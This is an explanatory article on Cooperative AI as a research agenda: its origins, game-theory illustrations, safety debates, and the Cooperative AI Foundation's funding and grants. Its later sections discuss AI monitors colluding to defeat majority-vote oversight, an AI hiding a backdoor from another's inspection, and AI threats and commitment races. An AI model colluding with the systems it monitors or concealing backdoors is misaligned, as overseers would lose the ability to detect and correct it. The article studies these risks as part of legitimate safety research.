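# Cooperative AI as a safety research agenda, and the Cooperative AI Foundation

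## The agenda is written, 2019 to 2021

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, people and institutions can find and keep arrangements that benefit all of them when their interests partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name. The field studies cooperation problems, in which agents could all be better off but do not easily reach that outcome. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a driver, a government or a piece of software. Two countries have a cooperation problem if both would gain from reporting disease outbreaks early but each fears the consequences of admitting to one. Two drivers in heavy traffic have one if the first wants to cross several lanes and the second would make room if sure that the first would keep moving.

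Much research on AI safety studies how to get one AI system to do what one developer or user intends. Cooperative AI is concerned with a future in which many systems work for people who want different things. Two groups, with different motives, wrote research programmes on this at about the same time. One group, which included Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and Edward Hughes of the AI company DeepMind, had a first draft in August 2019.

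### Why capable agents might fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, works to reduce "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Its researcher Jesse Clifton wrote "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence". The paper appeared online in instalments from December 2019, and CLR published it as a whole in January 2020. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

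Clifton feared costly conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who rely on them, such as wars, extortion, and long standoffs that destroy value. The Center on Long-Term Risk was especially concerned about strategic threats against altruistic values, which it thought might be among the largest sources of expected future suffering. A threat works by promising something the target hates, and a powerful agent can promise something very bad. Even if AI systems stay under their owners' control, people with narrow but powerful tools could also make such threats or end up in such conflicts.

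Conflict between intelligent parties is puzzling because it wastes resources that they could have divided. Clifton illustrated this with two countries that dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. War is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both countries had a simulator they trusted, they could instead award the territory by a draw that the first country wins with probability *p*. Each side would expect the same share of the territory as from war, and neither would lose *c*. If they fight anyway, something must have prevented the draw.

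Clifton took the two most likely obstacles from the political scientist James Fearon, who set them out in 1995. The first is private information. Each country knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it, so the two may never agree on *p*. The second is that countries may be unable to commit, meaning to bind themselves credibly to a future action. The loser of the draw, for example, can still attack. A country that expects to grow weaker is also tempted to fight now, because its rival may not keep its promises once power has shifted.

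Machines could change both conditions. An AI agent might let others inspect its workings, rewrite itself so that it cannot break a promise, or build a successor that will keep the promise. This credibility would make contracts easier to agree on and threats easier to believe. Clifton worried about "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself to a tough position first, like two drivers on a collision course who both throw their steering wheels out of the window. One of the agenda's open questions is whether a better theory of commitment would make threats more effective.

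Clifton's proposed research falls under six headings, from governance to the foundations of decision theory. The governance questions include whether a world with one dominant AI power would be safer than one with several. The credibility heading includes open-source game theory, the study of players who can read each other's source code. The bargaining heading includes the "surrogate goal". An agent with a surrogate goal commits to responding to threats as though it cared about some stand-in, so that an extortionist targets the stand-in and carrying out the threat harms nothing of value.

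Clifton sketched a scheme for experiments with the machine learning of the day, in which two learning agents, or their overseers, agree on a measure of joint welfare and on the behaviour that maximises it. Each agent then switches to a punishing policy if it detects that the other has departed from that behaviour. The harshest punishment, never cooperating again, sustains the agreement in theory but had done badly in empirical comparisons of strategies, so Clifton suggested training more forgiving strategies. The two remaining headings cover people's reactions to AI agents' promises and threats, and reasoning by agents with limited computing power.

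According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk currently prioritizes work on malicious character traits in language models and on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with.

In an update on its multi-agent work, the Center on Long-Term Risk called greater cooperativeness among AI systems "robustly valuable" for everyone who cares about the long-run future, whether or not they share the center's ethics. It pointed to the Cooperative AI agenda as a case for cooperativeness that others had made on different grounds.

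### Drawing the boundary of a field

The Cooperative AI workshop's organisers addressed the whole field of AI. They circulated a statement of their aims to possible co-organisers in June 2020, and the workshop took place on 12 December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the workshop's announcement, *Cooperative AI*, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) asked for papers on negotiation, trust, commitment and market design, among other topics. Fearon was an invited speaker. The long paper that Dafoe and colleagues wrote to accompany the event is dated 15 December. According to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, that paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation.

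Dafoe and colleagues worried that without a precise scope, the term "cooperative AI" could become "an amorphous cloud of meaning" that took in aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. They therefore defined it by the problem it addresses, as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The work might produce machine agents that cooperate well, tools such as translation software that help people cooperate, or insights for the sciences that already study cooperation. They acknowledged that most of the ingredients already existed, and called founding a field a "bet" that researchers in these areas would get further by talking to one another.

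The boundary with alignment matters most for safety. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the intentions of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Dafoe and colleagues call this a vertical coordination problem, because the human has priority over the machine. Horizontal coordination is between several principals whose preferences all count, or between the agents acting for them. Suppose two firms each send a perfectly obedient AI agent to negotiate a contract. Each firm has solved its vertical problem, but the talks can still collapse, and one agent can still threaten the other on its owner's behalf.

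This division explains why Cooperative AI takes agents' fundamental preferences as given, which may look odd in work with safety ambitions. A researcher in the field asks how a buyer and seller can reach a good bargain, not whether the buyer ought to want the goods. This makes the problem fairly well defined for a given set of agents, but somebody else must decide who belongs in the set. One of the parties could be an AI system with preferences that nobody intended. A good bargain between some agents can also harm those left out, a danger to which Dafoe and colleagues devoted a chapter.

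They also argued that machine learning research had focused on the wrong games. A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Games range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the rest, to pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. Those in between are called mixed-motive games, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Pure conflict is rare among possible games. With two players who have two options each, there are 144 distinct ways to rank the outcomes, and the great majority leave some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always creates some common interest, if only because two players can gang up on the other. Yet the celebrated successes of game-playing AI came in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict.

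To check that impression, Dafoe and colleagues counted citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to guess which kind of game a paper on multi-agent situations studied, then looked at which kinds each discipline cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), about 10–15% of papers' multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

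Keywords are a crude measure, as the authors acknowledge. Even in machine learning, the large majority of these citations went to something other than pure conflict, so the count is evidence only of relative emphasis. Machine learning gave games of pure conflict, which seldom occur, several times as much attention as neighbouring fields did. This emphasis had a respectable reason, since two-player games of pure conflict are mathematically convenient. An efficient computation finds a strategy with a guaranteed worst case, but these games give an agent no opportunity to learn cooperation.

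### Four capabilities, in four small games

Most of the paper is about the abilities that cooperation requires, which the authors call "cooperative competence" and later writers often call cooperative intelligence. The authors sort these abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and introduce them with games small enough to solve by hand. In each game, two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. "Cooperate" is the choice that gives the best joint result if both players make it.

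| Game | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Column cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assurance game | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

**Understanding.** In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, because C gives Column 1 if Row joins and 0.5 if not, while D gives 0. Row gets 1 from either problem if they work on it together. If Row knows Column's preferences, Row picks C and both get 1. Otherwise, let *q* be the probability Row assigns to Column choosing C. C is then worth *q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) to Row and D is worth 1 − *q*, so C is the better choice only if *q* exceeds 11/21, or about 52%. If Row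 thinks Column is equally likely to choose either problem, Row picks D and gets 0, while Column works on C alone and gets 0.5. Neither has a motive to cheat, so the loss comes entirely from Row not knowing Column's preferences.

Besides understanding preferences, agents have to predict the effects of their actions, the behaviour of others, and sometimes what others believe about *their* beliefs. More understanding does not always help them cooperate. If two players know how many times they will repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on far enough, they can reason back from the last round and will betray each other in the first. Players who reason less deeply may go on cooperating.

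**Communication.** In the Stag Hunt both players know all the payoffs, and that is still not enough. Two hunters can catch a stag together, for 1 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who settles for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. The game has two equilibria, that is, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Suppose the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag is then worth

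*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2) = 2.2*p* − 1.2,

which beats the hare's 0 only when *p* is above 6/11, about 55%. At even odds a sensible hunter takes the hare, and so does the other, though both would rather have had the stag.

Row can fix this by saying "stag". If Column believes it, Column's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes hunting stag best for Row too. Both players must understand the word the same way, which is a real obstacle between humans and machines, and the message must arrive in time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow installed their hotline afterwards.

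Communication helps less as interests diverge. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves. One can announce "I am going straight", but the other can pretend not to have heard. If both ignore the announcements and each decides by a coin toss, which is also an equilibrium with these payoffs, they crash one time in four. As possible remedies, Dafoe and colleagues point to signals that are not worth faking, rules that reward honesty, and cryptography that lets someone use private data for one narrow purpose and no other.

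In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly cannot swerve has made an unconditional commitment. The other driver must then choose between swerving for a payoff of 0.5 and crashing, so they swerve, and the committed driver gets the larger payoff.

An unconditional commitment to cooperate doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player's partner cooperates, the player gets 1 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting (the usual word for not cooperating). If the partner defects, the player gets −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so both players defect and get 0 when they could each have had 1. If one player promises to cooperate unconditionally, the other still does better by defecting. Communication and understanding don't help either, because both players already understand the game. But if Row makes a *conditional* commitment, to cooperate if and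 only if Column does, Column can choose only between mutual cooperation, worth 1, and mutual defection, worth 0, and so cooperates.

Such commitments are hard to make alone, because they bind a person to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. In ordinary life, most are probably contracts, which need everyone's consent and usually a court. The paper favours one exception, the American interstate compact on the popular vote, under which each state promises its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote if enough other states promise the same. For AI agents, it mentions reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, self-executing digital contracts and tamper-resistant hardware. The same mechanisms underlie the paper's hopes and CLR's fears, because a mechanism that makes a promise credible will often make a threat credible too.

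**Institutions.** Where players cannot commit themselves, the rules around them may make cooperation possible. The simplest way to change the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat it with no fixed end. Suppose that each round matters *δ* times as much as the one before, with *δ* between 0 and 1, and that Column plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Row's last move. If Row always cooperates, Row gets 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*). If Row always defects, Row gets 1.5 once and 0 ever after. Row therefore gets more by cooperating when *δ* exceeds 1/3. The same threshold applies if Row defects once and then cooperates again, which gains 0.5 now and loses 1.5 in the next round. Players who care even moderately about the future can therefore cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements.

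Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who expect betrayal will go on betraying each other, which is also an equilibrium. A group therefore needs shared expectations as well. Dafoe and colleagues use "institution" broadly enough to include these expectations. The term covers conventions such as driving on one side of the road, norms that people enforce with informal punishment, and formal bodies with rules and officers. One kind can grow into another. For example, users of a file-sharing network may at first refuse to share with people who do not share, and the network's designers may later write that rule into the software by slowing freeloaders' downloads.

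Fearon conjectured that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important half of the subject. Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning might help. People would state what an institution should achieve, and an AI system would search for rules that achieve it. But they cautioned that these rules might be harder to explain, even if they performed better, and part of the appeal of a simple vote is that everyone can see how it works.

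### The comment in *Nature*

The 2020 paper, with several hundred references, was unlikely to reach many people outside computer science. In May 2021 Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel published a four-page comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, and Horvitz, of Microsoft, had helped to organise the workshop but had not co-written the 2020 paper.

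The comment replaced the four capabilities with a simpler division based on who cooperates with whom. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter. AI systems may have to cooperate with each other, as in the card game Hanabi or the board game Diplomacy. They may have to cooperate with people, which requires working out what a person wants and, when several people are involved, understanding their norms and institutions. They may also help people cooperate with each other, as machine translation does.

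The six authors gave general readers another reason for urgency. AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people daily while understanding little about them, and the authors thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The case for a separate field depends on this 2021 forecast. If systems became good at cooperating simply by becoming more capable, there would be little need to fund the work on its own.

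Shah agreed with the goals but was less certain about the method. The authors favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by playing with and against each other over many rounds. Shah found this plausible but not obvious, and could imagine that fine-tuning a large language model to be cooperative, using human judgments, would be better.

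## The dispute over whether it makes AI safer, 2020 to 2026

The case for Cooperative AI as safety research depends on two claims. The first is that the research improves agents' ability to settle their differences more than it improves their ability to threaten, deceive or gang up on others. The second is that it achieves something ordinary AI development would not have produced anyway. Someone who values cooperation highly can still doubt both claims.

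### What the founders conceded

Dafoe and colleagues describe three ways their own field could do harm. The first is exclusion, because cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate and may hurt everyone else. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of the dark web help criminals trust each other. Bidders in an auction can collude, and pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

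The second is coercion, or getting something from others through threats or force. An agent whose partners have different interests has to learn to send messages they take as honest and to spot dishonest ones, and swindling requires the same two skills.

The third is that cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, so it may be hard to teach cooperation without teaching those too. A contract works because each side accepts punishment for breaking it, and rivalry between groups has been one of the main drivers of cooperation within each group. Developers who want AI systems that cooperate well may therefore have to train them in contests, where they will also learn to fight.

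Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless proposed a "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off on balance. They gave three arguments for it, and each has a gap.

One argument is that cooperators gain directly while outsiders suffer only side effects, so if nearly everyone becomes better at cooperating, the gains should usually outweigh the harm. But the harm to outsiders can exceed the cooperators' gains. A price-fixing cartel, for example, typically costs its customers more than it earns its members, because some customers stop buying. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that the argument depends on the social context and on which skills improve.

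They also argued that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess rivals both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They admitted that this argument works best for threats that only transfer wealth. For destructive threats they relied on deterrence, and said that nuclear weapons had not made the world more destructive because leaders who had them became more careful. A few decades without nuclear war are weak evidence for this, since a single failure of deterrence could be catastrophic. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries each programme their weapons to answer any attack with annihilation. The threats are evenly matched, but one country's detection system malfunctions and sets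 off an exchange that kills everyone.

The last argument is historical. Cells combined into organisms, and tribes into cities and states, which suggests that large cooperative structures do better than small parasitic ones. But "better" here means that they survived and spread. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe himself said that the median person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, even as societies grew much larger. In the same interview he called the hypothesis "probably true" and compared cooperation to trade, which can shut out a former business partner but has eventually benefited virtually everyone.

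### Advancing some skills faster than others

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that grew out of the 2020 paper, adopted a narrower aim than raising cooperative skill in general. It wants to support "differential progress", in which capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments advance faster than dual-use ones. A dual-use capability can help with cooperation but also with deception, manipulation or threats. Because the criterion is relative, a project can advance some dual-use skill and still meet it.

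Applying the criterion requires measuring both kinds of progress. Jesse Clifton, who had written the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, gave a seminar for the foundation in March 2022 called *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. They argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve welfare, and that nobody could tell whether it was succeeding without a rigorous definition and measure (Clifton and Martin, 2022). They offered what they called "early-stage work" towards both. In late 2025 the foundation still said on its website that defining cooperative intelligence needed further research.

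*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (December 2025) made a more definite proposal. It starts from a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and adds a wide range of co-players. It then keeps only situations in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. Such a test gives an agent no credit for threats. But an agent that scores higher could also have become better at making threats elsewhere, which the test does not measure.

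### A test in the game of Chicken

Dafoe and colleagues had asked whether some commitment devices might favour cooperation over coercion. Perhaps *multilateral* devices such as contracts, which need everyone's consent, are safer than *unilateral* ones, which an agent can use alone. The game of Chicken is simple enough to check this. Each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

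If neither driver can commit and both decide by coin toss, each expects a payoff of 0.75. If only Row can lock the steering wheel, doing so raises Row's payoff by 0.75 to 1.5 and lowers Column's by 0.25 to 0.5. The two payoffs add up to 2, the same total as when both drivers swerve. Anyone who measures social welfare by adding up payoffs will therefore rate successful bullying as highly as a fair agreement.

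Now suppose both drivers have the device, and each decides whether to use it before seeing what the other has done. If neither uses it, they toss coins as before. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing is worth 1.5(1 − *c*), and holding back is worth 0.5*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*). The two are equal when *c* is 0.6, so in the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each commits 60% of the time. Both commit, and crash, in 36% of cases. Neither commits in another 16%, and a quarter of those cases also end in a crash.

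| What the drivers can do | Row expects | Column expects | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can commit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Only Row can commit alone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Both can commit alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |
| They can commit only jointly | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the third row, both drivers gain the same skill and end up worse off than if neither had it, so coercive gains do not always cancel out.

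The last row supports the suggestion about contracts. Both drivers will sign an agreement to swerve, because it gives them 1 each, more than the 0.75 they would otherwise expect. They would also sign if each could commit alone, since without a contract they would then expect only 0.6 each. But if only Row can commit alone, Row expects 1.5 without a contract and has no reason to accept 1. Contracts also protect only the people who sign them. Two firms that agree to fix prices have made a multilateral commitment, and their customers pay more as a result. Multilateral devices therefore favour cooperation among the parties, provided that none of them already has an advantage over the others, but they do nothing to prevent exclusion.

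### If the skills are coming anyway

People in the field generally accept that cooperative skills are dual-use. They often answer that AI developers are building these skills anyway, so researchers should study them as they appear and promote their beneficial uses.

That answer is reasonable, but it weakens another part of the case. In their 2021 comment in *Nature*, Dafoe and his co-authors thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. But if dangerous social skills emerge that way, cooperative ones might too. Both claims can be true only if the underlying skills emerge without dedicated research but the ability to use them for joint gain does not, which is a question for experiments.

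Making AI systems nice may not be enough to avoid the problem. Today's chatbots already seem nice, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that being nice is different from being good at cooperation. Chatbots mostly talk to one user at a time and seldom have to solve cooperation problems, so he thought it an open question how skilled they are. He also expected AI agents to become less nice once they bargain for people, because people want a delegate who is faithful to them rather than generous to the other side. The agents would then need the skill to find a deal that suits both sides.

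### Whether alignment would be enough

A second doubt is that alignment research would also solve the problem of cooperation, or at least matters more. Critch took nearly the opposite view. In November 2020, a month before the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, he scored ten fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* by how much they help to prevent AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective. His scores for five of the fields illustrate his view. A higher "neglect" score means Critch thought the field was getting too little attention.

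| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work) | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Preference learning (inferring what a person wants) | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

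Critch ranked preference learning, which is central to alignment, at the bottom. He gave high scores to fields that could help governments make demands of AI companies. A company can less easily dismiss a rule as technically impossible if researchers have already published a method for meeting it than if they are ten years from one.

Critch did not endorse Cooperative AI as a whole, however. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method that the *Nature* comment favoured, 2 out of 10. He expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger society. He thought the most useful projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since conflict between fleets could do collateral damage to people. But he warned that even these projects could help machines collude and gradually exclude humans.

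Critch's post on multipolar failure followed a few months later. In its main story, companies hand more and more decisions to AI and trade increasingly with each other. They keep expanding production until they have used up resources people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which favours whoever produces faster. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a pattern that persists whichever agents carry out its steps.

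A commenter objected that this sounded like ordinary misalignment, asking why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders, and why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would have told the AI not to consult it regularly, because consultation slows a firm down, and the AI would obey. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree that all of them will.

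The two also disagreed about how much preserving human values would reduce efficiency. The commenter expected very little loss, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that early on, firms that ignored human values could quickly outcompete the rest. He concluded that one more thoughtful researcher would do more good working on bargaining between AI-enhanced companies or countries than on alignment, which companies already want for their own reasons. He would change his mind if the biggest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

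The commenter's questions expose a weak step in the story. It ends in extinction only if all the boards want a halt and still never get one, from each other or from a government. A milder version, in which firms take risks they all regret, requires much weaker assumptions.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three rival AI booking services in San Francisco learn to make phantom reservations to guarantee their own users a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner. Every system has done its job, and better alignment between each service and its users would not help, because the users' interests conflict.

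A more ambitious argument is that alignment is enough. People with aligned AI systems could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate, and systems cleverer than today's researchers would presumably do it better. This is a serious objection to doing the research now, but it depends on the systems getting the chance before anyone makes an irreversible choice. In a hurried competition, a developer may deploy an AI already committed to a tough bargaining position, and a later, wiser system could not undo the result.

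Rohin Shah argued in 2021 that an AI system that is better at cooperating with humans in particular should be easier to align with its principal. He thought the agenda could also reduce existential risk by helping AI systems avoid traps such as bargaining failures, and by making them better at helping others cooperate on problems such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. He was most hopeful about helping others cooperate, because he thought it offered the most room for improvement.

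### Whether capable AIs would make peace unaided

Since conflict is wasteful, one might expect very capable AIs to avoid it without help from researchers. If they did, work on AI conflict would be unnecessary.

That work matters only if highly capable AIs sometimes end up in costly conflict, and if alignment is not enough to prevent such conflict or the conflict can be reduced without alignment.

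The first condition could hold in several ways. AIs may become able to do great damage before they can make credible agreements. Two of them may make incompatible commitments, like drivers in a game of chicken who both lock their steering wheels. Or an AI may not regard the conflict as a cost at all because it acquired something like spite in training, which better promises and fuller disclosure would not remove.

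Part of the second condition is that alignment could be unnecessary. The idea is that developers might fail to give an AI the goals they intended and still keep spite out of it, for example by choosing training environments that do not reward spite. A misaligned AI without spite would still be dangerous, but it might be less inclined to fight destructive wars.

Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a reason to doubt that AIs will easily trust each other. Two AIs might let each other inspect their artificial neurons, but one could have hidden a backdoor in its own design that reverses the meaning of what the other reads and is too subtle for the other to find. He also described a more hopeful idea, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Two rival AIs could build a third one together, each checking that it has no secret bias, and then let it decide for both. If the checking works, this might solve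 many commitment problems.

Trivedi and colleagues dispute a related claim, that a sufficiently capable system could predict how everyone else will respond and plan accordingly. They reply that the others respond to the prediction. Financial markets have remained hard to predict despite decades of improving models, because traders act on forecasts and so make them wrong. An AI that models its rivals must also model their models of it, and so on, until it stops and treats them as fixed even though they are not.

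This is a good argument against relying on one brilliant planner. It is weaker against relying on several brilliant negotiators, who do not need to predict each other if they can sign a binding agreement. The paper also poses a problem for the foundation's criterion. Trivedi and colleagues hold that cooperation emerges from the way many parties adapt to each other, and is not a capability to scale up. If they are right, a researcher who measures the skills of individual agents may miss much of what makes a group cooperate. The disagreement is within the field, since Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both this paper and the one that named Cooperative AI.

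### Cooperation against people

The most serious safety objection is that AIs may cooperate too well. Many plans for controlling powerful AI use some systems to watch others. Suppose three AI monitors vote on whether an action is safe, and each wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority approves only 2.8% of harmful actions. If the monitors can collude with each other, or with the system they are watching, that protection disappears.

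Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that collusion between AIs is probably one of the biggest downsides of the Cooperative AI programme for AI safety. Even without plotting, AIs may find each other better partners than humans, because they may be able to exchange proposals and credible promises at a speed and in a vocabulary that people cannot follow. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to factory farming. Humans have become much better at cooperating with each other, and animals that cannot negotiate have suffered as a result. Dafoe agreed that this might be a cautionary tale for humans.

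Dafoe still backed the programme, for two reasons. He thought researchers should put the question at the top of their agenda and examine which parts of the field are worth pursuing. He also thought global coordination so important to a good outcome that more cooperatively skilled AI was worth the bet. The second reason is a judgment about priorities and gives no grounds for thinking collusion unlikely. Someone who expects safety to depend mainly on AIs monitoring other AIs could agree with him about coordination and still reject the bet.

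This risk varies across the field. Training AI agents to strike deals with each other is directly relevant to it. Teaching them to understand and keep agreements with humans, or building tools that help people negotiate, adds less to what AIs could do together without people's knowledge. These last two are the second and third routes Shah described, and he was already most hopeful about the third, the negotiation tools.

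## The Cooperative AI Foundation and what it has funded, 2021 to 2026

Funding Cooperative AI research means taking a side in these disputes, at least implicitly. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity with six employees in 2024, has funded such research since 2021, almost entirely with one donor's money.

### The donor and the board

Dafoe and his co-authors announced the foundation in their *Nature* comment of May 2021. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, pledged $15 million to it. The center described its purpose on the foundation's first web page as improving the quality of life of future generations. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, the center renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

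Macroscopic gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It works on existential risks from conflict, on catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and on the welfare of AI systems. It has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, so both groups that wrote the early agendas have links to Macroscopic. It was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

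The five founding trustees were Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Ruairi Donnelly and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei left in March 2025 and Donnelly in June. OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* lists five current trustees: Hadfield (chair), Dafoe, Thore Graepel, Jesse Clifton, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Dafoe and Graepel work for Google DeepMind. Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, the foundation's main funder. Having a donor's employee on the board is not unusual for a charity with one large donor, but it means the board is not independent of its funder.

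From 2022 to 2024 the foundation received about £6.8 million and spent about £4.2 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. About two-thirds of the spending went on grants. A committee that includes outside advisers recommends which applications to accept. The trustees decide on grants above £50,000 and the executives on smaller ones, according to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The threshold was £200,000 a year earlier, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), so the trustees now decide on many grants that they used to leave to the executives.

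### How it chooses projects

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. A project is important if it is likely to make advanced AI more cooperative for everyone's benefit, which may differ from what matters most in the researcher's own discipline. It is neglected if it probably would not happen without the foundation's support. There is less reason to fund a group when several others are already working on the same problem. A project is tractable if it is in an area where researchers can expect to make progress. The foundation also looks for differential progress, as described earlier.

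The Cooperative AI Foundation gave more specific guidance to the first PhD fellowship applicants. It thinks the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives, so it is much less likely to rate work highly if all the agents share a goal. It generally rejects work on aligning one AI system with one person. It prefers problems with very large consequences, such as severe conflict involving AI systems, to narrower ones such as coordination between self-driving cars. It is also wary of results that depend on features of today's systems.

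The foundation gives priority to improvements that will come over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. But when it advertised for its first chief executive in 2026, it said that advanced agents were on course to enter society much sooner than people had expected. This shorter timeline weakens the case for funding theory that would take fifteen years to become useful.

Neglectedness is the hardest of the three criteria to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the foundation had not paid.

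### The grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation described twelve research grants, worth about $2.7 million plus £176,370 and €172,000, in a list last updated in December 2024. It published descriptions of five more in July 2025 and had made another four that it had not yet described (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The table shows the seventeen published grants, with the five newer ones last.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
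|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Game theory for AI agents |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | Agents that learn alongside other learners |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | The Melting Pot contest |
| Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | Steering what other agents learn |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions |
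| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | When large groups of learners cooperate unprompted |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | Leaders whose commitments induce others to cooperate |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | Aligning an AI system with a group |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge who helped and who hindered |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception in language models |
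| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative agents are |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | How norms emerge among self-interested agents |
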